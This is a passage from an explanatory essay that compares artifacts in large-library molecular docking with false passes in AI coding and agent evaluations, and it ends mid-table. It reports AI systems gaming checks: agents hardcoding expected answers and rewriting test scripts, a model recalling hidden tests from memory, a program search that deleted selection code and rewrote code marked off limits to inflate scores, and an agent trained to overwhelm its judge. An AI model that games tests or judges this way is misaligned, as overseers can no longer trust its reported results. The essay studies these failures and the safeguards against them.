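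The top-scoring molecules didn't follow this pattern. Their scores improved faster than the others' did as the library grew, but when the researchers examined these molecules, they didn't fit the receptor especially well. At D4, the program had bent many of them into unrealistic, strained shapes, as in the cruzain docking. At σ2, it had underestimated the energy some of them needed to leave the water. At σ2 and 5-HT2A, it had put the wrong electric charges on some atoms or docked the wrong *tautomer*. Tautomers are forms of a molecule that differ in where a hydrogen atom sits, and the program can give a high score to a form that hardly exists in water.

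In the σ2 screen of 1.3 billion molecules, over 98% of the top 100 were wrong tautomers. Beyond the top 100,000, such artifacts almost disappeared.

Ranking brought these errors to the top, as it did with the rare bug in the earlier best-of-N example. The library did not change in response to the results, so a search can find flaws in a checker without feedback.

The group gives a simple example in which one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact, every artifact outranks every other molecule, and the chemists can test only 100.

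| Molecules docked | Artifacts in the library | Artifacts among the top 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 10 | 10 |
| 10 million | 100 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 100 |

Artifacts make up 0.001% of the library at every size. The problem is that the number of tests stays the same as the library grows. If the chemists with a billion molecules could test the top 100,000, only 10% of those would be artifacts, as in the smaller screen.

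Researchers can fix an error in the program once they notice it, but the errors are hard to find in advance. Before a large screen, chemists usually check that the program ranks known binders above *decoys*, similar molecules that probably don't bind. One of the group's checks for 5-HT2A used 2,050 decoys. If one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact, a set of that size has about a 2% chance of containing one. The errors also differ from protein to protein, so a correction made for D4 may not help at σ2.

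### Choosing from further down the list

The group's remedy doesn't require knowing what the artifacts look like. Researchers had already tested about 500 molecules each for D4 and σ2, with scores from good to poor. The hit rate rose as the scores improved and then leveled off. In a billion-molecule screen, hundreds of thousands of molecules may score well enough to be on this plateau, where molecules with better scores are hardly more likely to bind. Chemists therefore lose little by passing over some of the top scorers.

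The group proposed choosing 20 molecules from each of five ranges: ranks 1–100, 101–1,000, 1,001–10,000, 10,001–100,000 and 100,001–1,000,000. In the billion-molecule example, the 10,000 artifacts fill the first three ranges, so 60 of the 100 chosen molecules are artifacts instead of all 100. In the group's simulations, where some artifacts scored less well, this method cut the share of artifacts among the molecules chosen from the larger libraries from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

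That still wastes a lot of tests, and the method makes sense only for very large libraries. In a library of a million molecules, the last range would contain the worst 90%.

*Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* gives a rule of thumb based on three earlier screens. Hit rates are highest from about the top one in 100,000 molecules, and artifacts start to appear above the top one in a million. In a library of 13.2 billion molecules, the artifacts would be somewhere in the top 13,200.

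Neither rule helps with docking's ordinary errors. Every score is somewhat too high or too low, and many molecules that don't bind rank well because their scores are too high. Unlike the rare artifacts, these false hits are spread fairly evenly through the upper part of the list, so choosing from lower ranks doesn't avoid them. Shoichet's group says its strategy won't help with these false hits.

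### Did larger libraries give better real hits?

Laboratory results suggest that larger libraries are worth screening even if artifacts fill the top of the list. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares two docking screens against β-lactamase. Chemists tested 44 of the 99 million molecules docked in the first screen and 1,521 of the 1.7 billion docked in the second. The larger screen had twice the hit rate and yielded stronger and more varied inhibitors.

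The blogger medchemash reports in *Virtual screening. Validated* that five of 44 molecules (11.4%) were hits in the first screen and 290 of 1,296 (22.4%) were hits in the second. The second count leaves out molecules that behaved badly in the test or ranked outside the top 1%. The definition of a hit was generous and included inhibitors as weak as 400 micromolar.

The larger screen found more than 50 times as many inhibitors, but most of that increase came from testing about 29 times as many molecules. The doubling of the hit rate is also uncertain. The smaller screen had five successes in 44 tests, which is compatible with a true hit rate of about 5% to 24%, so it might have been nearly as good as the larger one. The study found that hit rates stabilized only after several hundred tests.

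It is fairer to compare the same number of molecules from each screen. When medchemash compares 44 from each, 21 from the larger library are hits (47.7%) and five from the smaller one are, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

The ChemSTEP team extended the comparison to 13.2 billion molecules. β-lactamase binds almost only negatively charged molecules, so the team docked the 360 million in the library with that charge, then made and tested 241 of the best-scoring ones. By a stricter definition of a hit, the hit rates for the three libraries were 2%, 25% and 37%. Among 187 high scorers from each of the two larger libraries, 27 inhibitors stronger than 13 micromolar came from the 13.2-billion library and 11 came from the 1.7-billion library. The strongest inhibitor from the larger library was almost four times as potent as the strongest from the smaller one.

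Aggregation probably doesn't explain these results, since the tests included detergent and none of the ten strong inhibitors the team checked formed particles. But the researchers knew this enzyme extremely well by then, and they acknowledge that experience can raise a docking screen's hit rate. They tried to control for this by comparing the new screen with one they had run recently.

Evidence from other proteins is more limited. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares libraries of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules. The larger library gave more potent molecules. Some of these changed the receptor's activity at low concentrations, while none from the smaller library had a measurable effect on that activity. But the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library, which they considered too few.

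*Identification of potent high-affinity secondary nucleation inhibitors of Aβ42 aggregation* describes a search for molecules that interfere with the clumping of a protein fragment linked to Alzheimer's disease. The paper says it is "broadly accepted" that artifacts worsen hit rates on difficult targets as libraries grow. Yet its search of 539 million molecules had a hit rate of 54%, after an earlier search of 1.9 million had found nothing. The two searches may also have differed in ways other than size.

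Most of these projects succeeded, and researchers are more likely to publish a success. By contrast, 96% of the compounds chosen for the first CACHE challenge failed. The ChemSTEP team expects docking to remain difficult for proteins with wide, shallow binding sites.

Larger libraries can still give better results despite having more artifacts at the top. A library that is 1,000 times larger has about 1,000 times as many artifacts, but it also has about 1,000 times as many real binders, including some very good ones. The chemists also removed unsuitable molecules and inspected many of the rest by eye before testing. The instructions for the DOCK program, *Filtering and Hit Picking*, include a step for removing strained molecules, the kind it mistakenly scored well at D4.

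### Using a second scoring method to find the artifacts

Inspecting molecules by eye doesn't scale well. A second scoring method could replace some of that inspection if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) reports a test of this idea by Shoichet and collaborators at three institutions, and Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) reports the numbers more fully.

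The researchers took more than 1,400 tested molecules from the 1.7-billion screen against β-lactamase and scored them again with FACTS, which estimates how water affects binding faster than usual methods do. They then plotted the new scores against the original ones. Most of the real inhibitors fell in one cluster, where the two methods roughly agreed. Of the 268 molecules outside that cluster, 262 showed no activity even at 200 micromolar.

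They then looked back at screens against other proteins. FACTS marked between 7% and 19% of the top docking hits as outliers. For six of the proteins, the outliers included no strong binders. For each of the other three, FACTS wrongly flagged one potent molecule.

In these tests, the researchers already knew which molecules worked. For a *prospective* test, they chose 128 high-scoring molecules from the β-lactamase screen that nobody had tested. FACTS flagged 39 as likely artifacts. The team had all 128 made, and tested them at 200 micromolar:

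| | Active | Inactive | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged as likely artifacts | 0 | 39 | 39 |
| Not flagged | 51 | 38 | 89 |
| Total | 51 | 77 | 128 |

None of the flagged molecules worked, while 57% of the others did. Nineteen of the 51 active molecules were reasonably strong, with inhibition constants below 50 micromolar. The researchers checked the ten most potent for aggregation, and only one formed detectable particles.

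This is unusually good evidence, because the team paid to make molecules that it expected to fail. Finding no active molecules among 39 doesn't prove that the filter never rejects a real inhibitor. If 7% of flagged molecules were active, there would still be about a 6% chance of finding none. In the earlier test, six of 268 flagged molecules were active, which suggests a rate of around 2%.

The filter also missed half of the false hits. It caught 39 of the 77 inactive molecules and left 38. Without it, 60% of the molecules would have been false discoveries, and with it, 43% of the remaining ones were. (The team chose how many flagged and unflagged molecules to include, so the 60% doesn't describe the original screen.)

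The researchers compared FACTS with two slower methods. GBMV, which also estimates the effect of the water but uses more computation, flagged at most 24 of the artifacts and nine real inhibitors. *Absolute binding free energy perturbation* (AB-FEP) uses detailed simulations to estimate the energy difference between a molecule in water and the same molecule bound to the protein. It flagged 37 artifacts and no real inhibitors.

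GBMV's result shows that a slower method isn't necessarily a better filter. But the comparison favored FACTS, because the team had used FACTS to decide which molecules counted as likely artifacts.

### Can a second method sort out the other false hits?

After removing the artifacts, chemists want to know which of the remaining molecules bind. *On the Difficulty to Rescore Hits from Ultralarge Docking Screens* (Sindt, Bret and Rognan, 2025) compared eight scoring methods, from simple formulas to machine learning and quantum mechanics, on ten lists of hits that other researchers had already tested. The more sophisticated methods usually did best, but none reliably separated binders from inactive molecules on all ten lists. Adjusting each molecule's position by computer before scoring helped the physics-based methods slightly but made the simple formulas and machine-learning methods worse.

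Newer AI models predict a protein's shape and the position of a molecule in it together, which is called *co-folding*. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models on molecules from three large docking screens. Every molecule had been tested in the laboratory, so the researchers could see how well each method separated binders from nonbinders. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen nonbinder. Guessing would score 50%.

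| Protein | Molecules | Binders | Docking | Boltz-2 | AlphaFold 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β-lactamase | 1,293 | 247 | 76.5% | 68.1% | 60.5% |
| σ2 | 506 | 201 | 78.8% | 83.8% | 56.1% |
| D4 | 541 | 205 | about 71% | about 71% | 46.4% |

Docking beat both AI models on β-lactamase. Boltz-2 beat docking on σ2 and matched it on D4. AlphaFold 3 did worst on all three proteins, but Kim and colleagues used its confidence in its predicted structure as the score, which its developers didn't design to predict binding strength. Boltz-2 has a separate component that does predict binding strength.

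The same models did much better on molecules already known to bind. Kim and colleagues ran them on hundreds of molecules that bind a coronavirus protein and compared the predicted positions with X-ray structures. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% correctly, Boltz-2 53% and docking 40%. Boltz-2's predictions of binding strength also tracked the measured strength far better than docking scores did. A model can therefore predict well how a binder sits in the pocket and still be poor at recognizing a molecule that doesn't bind.

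The three docking lists were a biased test because docking had chosen most of the molecules. Kim and colleagues say this gave docking an advantage. For example, the lists can't include binders that Boltz-2 would have found but docking would have ranked too low to test. But the selection could also hurt docking, since many of the nonbinders were included because docking had scored them too highly. The lists did include some molecules with mediocre and poor docking scores, which makes the comparison somewhat fairer.

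Boltz-2 has done better in other tests. On a difficult collection of hits from very large docking screens, it beat all the earlier scoring methods by a wide margin. But it normally takes about 20 seconds per molecule on a graphics processor, so scoring 1.7 billion molecules would take one processor more than 1,000 years. *Boltzina* (2025) describes a faster version that uses positions from an ordinary docking program. On eight sets of laboratory screening data, this version clearly beat two docking programs but did worse than the full Boltz-2.

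But in that last test, Boltz-2's predictions stayed the same when researchers changed important parts of the binding site, and in some cases even when they replaced the whole protein. This suggests that its predictions may be partly based on whether a molecule looks like a drug, rather than on whether it fits the protein. Such a model could be accurate on familiar kinds of molecules and fail badly on unfamiliar ones.

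### Do these results conflict?

The studies mostly tested different things. The FACTS test measured whether a second method could identify molecules on which docking had made a gross error. Sindt and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, tested whether a method could separate all the binders from all the nonbinders. Most of those nonbinders had probably passed because of ordinary errors.

The first FACTS test included about 1,400 β-lactamase molecules, of which about 300 were active and 1,100 inactive. FACTS flagged 262 of the inactive molecules and six of the active ones. If we grade these flags the same way as the scores in the table, FACTS gets about 61% by a rough calculation, which is worse than Boltz-2's 68% on largely the same molecules. Its flags were still very reliable, since 98% of the molecules it flagged were inactive, but they caught only about a quarter of the false hits.

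A second method can catch a gross error because it is unlikely to make the same one. If docking gives a molecule an absurdly good score because it underestimates the energy needed to move the molecule out of water, a method that treats water differently will probably give a very different score. But both methods might overrate an ordinary false hit only slightly, so their scores would not differ much. The methods may also share a weakness, such as ignoring entropy.

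Kim and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's errors in placing molecules had a correlation of 0.72 with those of Chai-1, another co-folding model, and 0.45 with those of docking. A co-folding model is therefore probably more useful as a second method for checking docking than for checking another co-folding model.

The two kinds of error aren't perfectly distinct, and slow, detailed simulations may help with both. *Shape-Based Virtual Screening of a Billion-Compound Library Identifies Mycobacterial Lipoamide Dehydrogenase Inhibitors* reports six real hits among 88 tested compounds. Docking scores couldn't distinguish the hits from the other compounds, but AB-FEP simulations ranked all six in the top 12. This is impressive, but it comes from a single small set, and the researchers already knew which compounds were hits when they ran the simulations.

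The evidence for filtering out gross errors is stronger, but also limited. The prospective test involved one protein, and as Practical Fragments notes, the researchers have tried the filter only with the DOCK program. Libraries are still growing, and the researchers expect that with trillions of molecules, "there may be hundreds of thousands of cheating artifacts."

At that scale, even a very good filter may not be enough by itself. In the billion-molecule example, a filter that catches 95% of the 10,000 artifacts leaves 500, which still fill the top 100 places. It would have to catch 99.9% to leave only ten. Combining the 95% filter with the five rank ranges would reduce the artifacts to about 29 of the 100 chosen molecules, compared with 60 using the rank ranges alone. If ordinary errors were as common among the other 71 as among the unflagged β-lactamase molecules, about 40 of the 100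 would really bind.

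## How do wrong AI solutions pass tests and AI judges?

In the docking screens, ordinary errors were spread through the upper part of the list, while rare gross errors ranked at the top. AI systems produce both kinds. Most wrong programs that pass contain a mistake the tests don't cover, but a few pass because the search found a way around the test. Unlike a chemical library, an AI system can then build on that workaround.

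### Right on the tests, wrong elsewhere

The best evidence on ordinary errors comes from SWE-bench, a set of tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives a real bug report or request, called an *issue*, and the code as it was before developers addressed it. The agent writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, and the benchmark runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the patch hasn't broken anything. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, according to its article *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). This subset became a standard measure of AI coding ability.

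The projects' developers wrote the tests to check their own fixes, so they didn't need to anticipate every way someone else might get a fix wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three AI agents. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed along with the original fix. When the researchers ran each project's full set of tests, they found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) were wrong.

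They then had a language model try to write new tests on which the AI's patch and the developers' patch gave different results. It succeeded for 260 patches, or 29.6%. A patch can differ from the developers' version and still be right, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when creating a point with real ones. The developers repaired the faulty check. The AI's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let through points with imaginary coordinates. Like this one, half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something else. Another six fixed the issue for only some inputs.

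From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of passing patches were wrong, which raised the agents' scores by about six percentage points. They counted every undecided patch as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) used GPT-5 to write tougher tests for the same 500 tasks. GPT-5 wrote some tests for lines of code that the fix affected but no existing test ran. It also wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then added tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

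One of these tasks concerned how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password must be text, but a user might set it as a number. The original test used only the password "secret", so 25 patches passed without converting numbers to text.

The researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by cause. The logic was wrong in 47, and 35 were incomplete, usually because they handled the main case but missed unusual ones. Most of the other 18 mishandled types of data or values at the edge of a range. The old tests often ran the faulty code but didn't check the right thing about the result. GPT-5's first attempt at new tests exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks. Adding tests for the lines that no test had run raised this only to 198, and the tests based on deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251.

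Tougher tests can also reject correct work. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found that the new tests for 53 of them required a detail specific to the developers' own patch. They corrected those tests before calculating the final results, but the 53 tasks still account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, more than twice their share, so some of the corrected tests may still be too strict. Without these tasks, the tests rejected 1,683 patches, or about 15%.

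An earlier tool, UTBoost, had rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or 1%, so estimates of how many passing patches are wrong depend heavily on the second check. False passes also limit how accurate a system can be if it keeps trying until something passes.

### Would the project accept the patch?

Tests can't measure everything that developers want from a patch. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, hired four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI patches as they would any contribution. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The AI patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the reviewers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

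The maintainers accepted only a third to a half of the passing patches. But they approved only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the passing patches.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the issue or broke other code, and others because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so not all of the rejected patches were wrong. A patch that works but needs tidying is a false discovery only if the aim was code that the project could use immediately. Style probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, a standard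 that about 85% of the human patches met. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores.

The comparison put the AI systems at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, whereas human developers can normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI systems. METR warns that newer models might do better, and current models are much stronger than the ones tested.

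### Tests that only a model with inside knowledge can pass

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because the tests also rejected correct solutions. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, but at least 82 of the 500 tasks were flawed.

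In one task, the tests used a function called "get_annotation", a name that the issue never mentioned. A patch that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. A model could still pass if it had seen the developers' fix during training, which was possible because the projects' code is public. OpenAI found that every model it tested, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

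GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter that the issue hadn't clearly asked for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around that time and wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The patch may have been good, but the false discovery in such a case is about the model's programming ability, because passing the test also reflects what the model remembers about Django.

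OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, concluded that 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation, according to the forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. One participant in the discussion, who had separately audited the whole benchmark, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

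Harder tasks hadn't brought better tests, either. When Yu and colleagues wrote tougher tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. (They chose only tasks that at least one agent had passed, which makes the first figure somewhat larger.)

The research group Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no one should publish a coding leaderboard without an audit trail that includes a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

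### Two winning programs that skipped the task

None of the agents in these studies could see the hidden tests or try again after failing them. Many AI searches, however, use the checker's results to decide what to try next, which can lead them to a flaw in the checker.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for programs that save memory. When a language model reads a long text, it stores data about every *token* (a word or part of a word) in a memory called the KV cache. An eviction program discards the data for less important tokens, ideally without making the model's answers worse. A language model repeatedly rewrote such programs. An evaluator scored each version by how well another model could still answer questions about long texts, and the search built on the high-scoring versions.

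The researchers ran the search four times from the same starting program, with 500 rounds each time. In two of the runs, the best program scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, compared with 95.7 when nothing was discarded. These programs were supposed to discard 88% of the cache, so the researchers found the tiny difference suspicious. They checked which tokens the two programs had kept and found that both had kept every one.

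The original code put the most important tokens last and then took the required number from the end of the list. In both runs, the language model had deleted the five characters that made this selection, so the program returned the whole list. The evaluator measured the quality of the answers but never counted the tokens, so it gave its best scores to programs that dropped no tokens.

The team changed the evaluator to count the tokens and to treat the wrong number as an invalid result, whatever the quality of the answers. They also put the missing characters back into the two programs and tested them again:

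| Program | Score when discarding 88% of the cache |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing discarded, for comparison | 95.7 |
| Best program from the wider project | 84.6 |
| ChunkKV, an existing method | 69.2 |
| First winning program, corrected | 68.2 |
| Second winning program, corrected | 27.0 |

One of the supposed winners was thus about as good as an existing method, and the other was much worse.

A language model can easily delete a few characters by mistake, and nothing here suggests that this one was trying to cheat. The search then kept that version because it had the highest score, as in the earlier best-of-N example with the rare bug. More thorough testing with the same method didn't help because the full benchmark, like the quicker tests, didn't account for the number of tokens.

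A longer run went wrong in nearly the same way. After 1,073 rounds, its best program was real and scored about 90.7. By round 1,264, a program that scored about as well as discarding nothing had replaced it as the best. This time, the selection code was in a part of the program that comments marked as off limits, but the language model had rewritten it. The search software didn't enforce the markings, and its standard instructions to the model didn't mention them. The search then dropped the real program, so Poudel and colleagues went back to round 1,073 for the result they reported.

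They were fortunate that the false scores looked so implausible. A program that secretly kept a third of the tokens instead of 12% might have got a high but believable score, and perhaps nobody would have inspected it. The AlphaEvolve users described earlier also had to inspect programs to find out that high scores were false.

### AI judges that accept failed attempts

Some tasks, such as booking a restaurant table through a web browser, have no simple test. Developers often have a language model decide whether the agent succeeded by examining its long record of screenshots and clicks.

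*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful judge called the Universal Verifier. It writes a list of requirements before it sees what the agent did, because a model that wrote the list while grading the attempt tended to fit the requirements to the agent's behavior. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each requirement. Finally, it looks for harmful extras, such as a warranty the user didn't ask for.

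The researchers compared the Universal Verifier with the checkers that come with three benchmarks (WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench), using attempts by the small Fara-7B and the much larger GPT-5. In this table, the Universal Verifier's verdicts count as correct, and the last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success rate, benchmark's checker | Success rate, Universal Verifier | False pass rate | Share of accepted attempts that are false |
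| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 75% | 38% | 60% | 50% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 91% | 71% | 72% | 23% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32% | 16% | 23% | 60% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62% | 49% | 49% | 40% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 40% | 23% | 25% | 49% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 63% | 40% | 49% | 47% |

GPT-5 on WebVoyager had the highest false pass rate but the lowest share of false successes, because it completed most of the tasks. Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web showed the opposite pattern, because it failed most of its tasks.

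The Universal Verifier is the reference for comparison, but its verdicts are sometimes wrong. When the researchers tested it on two sets of attempts that people had labeled, it accepted just 1% of the failures in one set and 8% in the other, but rejected about a third of the successes in both. The table therefore probably counts some successful attempts as false passes.

The older judges did badly against human labels as well. WebVoyager's judge accepted 45% of the failures in one set and 60% in the other. WebJudge, the judge from Online-Mind2Web, accepted 22% and 40% of them. WebVoyager's judge sees the agent's closing statement but not the list of its actions, so a false claim of success can mislead it. The people who labeled the second set also made mistakes. After seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed about 17% of their verdicts, nearly always because it showed a failure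 they had missed.

A stronger language model made the older judges stricter, but they then rejected more good work. In the first set, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 cut the share of failures that WebVoyager's judge accepted from 45% to 10%, but raised the share of successes it rejected from 24% to 44%. Rosset and colleagues consider this only a modest improvement in overall agreement with people. The gain is larger for someone who mainly wants to avoid false discoveries, because the ratio of the judge's acceptance rate for successes to its acceptance rate for failures rose from about 1.7 to 5.6. The Universal Verifier's ratio was far higher.

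### An agent that learned to overwhelm its judge

These judges made their mistakes on agents that weren't trained to score well with them. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when an agent was trained against a judge. The benchmark, from Meta, simulates a smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a correct sequence that people prepared. It checks some details exactly, such as which email the agent replied to, and uses a language model to judge details that can vary, such as the wording of a message.

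The researchers used an early version of this verifier to reward an agent during training. In tasks that only required finding information, the agent learned to send increasingly complicated messages that contained no useful answer. These overwhelmed the judge, which accepted them. A correct attempt at these tasks consists of a single action, sending the answer, so the verifier had few other details to check exactly. The team added a second judgment about the style of the message, which stopped the exploit in later experiments.

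In a set of 450 attempts that people had labeled, only 1% of those the structured verifier accepted were wrong, compared with 47% when the same language model had to judge everything by itself. But the attempts came from agents running on various existing models, so the 1% may not hold for an agent that trains against the verifier. Froger and colleagues had also tested the verifier by altering correct sequences in ways that should or shouldn't matter. They note that such tests catch only the behavior that their designers anticipated.

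### Molecules don't respond to the test

A molecule in a screen has the same structure whatever the assay shows. Chemists can modify it in response to the result, and may have strengthened an artifact by mistake when they improved PTC-124, but they have to make and test each new molecule. An AI system can go through hundreds of versions automatically. It may also predict what the checker will test, as GPT-5.2 did with the hidden tests. It can learn from the checker's verdicts, like the agent trained on Gaia2. If nothing prevents it, it can also change code that the checker relies on, as happened in the longer cache search.

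This weakens several lessons from drug screening. The first is that a test's measured error rate will stay roughly the same for similar compounds. Developers can run known cheats through a checker before a search, as chemists do with known artifacts, but this measures how well the checker catches them before the search has started to adapt to it. A checker that rarely passes ordinary mistakes may still give little protection against a mistake that the search selected because it passes.

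A cascade of different checks is also less reliable when an AI search receives their results. Even if two checks have unrelated weaknesses, the search favors candidates that pass both, including any that exploit a separate flaw in each. Those candidates pass as easily as if the two checks shared a flaw. A test whose results guide the search also soon stops being independent of the candidates. In the cache search, for example, a second stage that Poudel and colleagues call "held-out" made up 75% of the score that guided the search.

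Similar successes in an AI search may all be copies of one trick, so they don't necessarily justify the confidence that chemists gain when several related molecules work. For example, the same deletion appeared in two separate cache runs, and their scores matched because both runs exploited the same flaw in the evaluator.

Chemists can avoid some docking artifacts by choosing molecules from further down the ranked list, because the number of artifacts in a library is fixed. But a search that builds on its best candidates can produce many variations of a successful exploit, which may fill the lower ranks too. It can also discard the real solutions, as the longer cache run did.

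These problems are less serious when the generator gets no feedback from the check. The SWE-bench agents wrote their patches without seeing the hidden tests, and most of the errors that researchers found look like ordinary oversights. But Yu and colleagues suggest that training which rewards passing tests encourages shallow fixes that do little more than satisfy the tests. They didn't test this idea, but if they are right, an agent can adapt to a type of checker during training, before any particular checker judges its work.

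## Which added checks and restrictions have worked on AI systems?

An AI search can adapt to its checker, so developers have added further checks and limited what the search can access and change. The evidence that these safeguards work is uneven. A few studies compared results with and without a safeguard, or compared a checker's judgments with people's. More often, the team that built a system reports that it used a safeguard and that the system worked.

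### Held-out tests and AI review of the code

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents an easy opportunity to cheat on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each problem came in a folder with a starter file for the solution, a file of test cases with their answers, and the script that ran the tests. An agent had ten minutes and could read or edit anything in the folder, so it could copy the expected answers into its program or change the tests. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

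To look for cheating, they ran the held-back tests once the agent had finished, checked whether it had edited or deleted the test files, and asked language models to read the problem and the final program. A person then reviewed the 27 solutions these methods flagged.

Nine of the problems had flawed tests, which rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, and the agents cheated in nine of their 27 attempts at these problems. On the other 145, outright cheating was rare. OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5) hardcoded answers once, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4) hardcoded them three times, and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 2.5 Pro) rewrote the test script once. Claude Code also wrote 30 "heuristic" programs, which handle some inputs properly and return a guess for the rest, for example by always answering 0 when the input is large.

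Gabor and colleagues conclude that AI judges were highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests added little. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the human reviewer every time. GPT-5's only mistake was flagging an honest solution.

That conclusion is about catching cheats. Someone who wants to avoid false discoveries also needs to reject honest mistakes, and here the held-out tests look much more useful. The published percentages imply that 276 solutions to the 145 problems passed the visible tests, and that 12 of those were unacceptable:

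| What was wrong with the solution | Solutions | Failed the held-out tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardcoded answers | 2 | 2 |
| Heuristic that didn't solve the whole problem | 6 | 3 |
| Honest attempt that was too slow or missed an unusual case | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

The held-out tests cut the false share of the hits from 4.3% to 1.1%. A judge looking for cheating would not be expected to flag honest attempts, so it could have caught at most eight of the 12 false hits. Together, the two methods could catch all 12. But the three heuristics that passed every test were found only because GPT-5 flagged them, so a wrong program that passed all the tests and looked honest would have counted as correct.

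The held-out tests probably missed those heuristics because they came from the same collection as the visible tests and had the same gaps. If 0 is the right answer for nearly every large input in the collection, a program that always answers 0 for large inputs will pass both sets. Randomly splitting one test suite exposes a program that memorized particular answers, but it doesn't provide an independent check. The judge used different evidence because it read the code, and a list of copied answers is easy to recognize in a single short file.

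AI judges may do worse on larger projects. Gabor and colleagues note that on another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, judges were much less accurate on SWE-bench tasks than on LiveCodeBench problems. The EvilGenie sample was also small. Across all the problems, GPT-5 missed two of 12 real cases of cheating, which is compatible with a true miss rate from about 2% to 48%.

The third method, checking for edited test files, caught no false discoveries. Gemini deleted the test script several times and rewrote it once, but its solutions were correct every time. The check adds almost no overhead, and it would matter a great deal with an agent that rewrote the tests in order to pass them.

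### Inspecting each program before the search builds on it

EvilGenie's judges read finished work. When a search builds on its best programs, checks need to catch false successes earlier, before they displace real ones. This displacement happened in the longer cache search.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a system called Vesper. After the evaluator has scored a program, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. The search can't use rejected programs as starting points for new ones.

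The researchers tested Vesper on one task, placing 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. They ran each version of the system twice with the same budget. In half of the versions, the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Best valid score with inspection | Best valid score without it |
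| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
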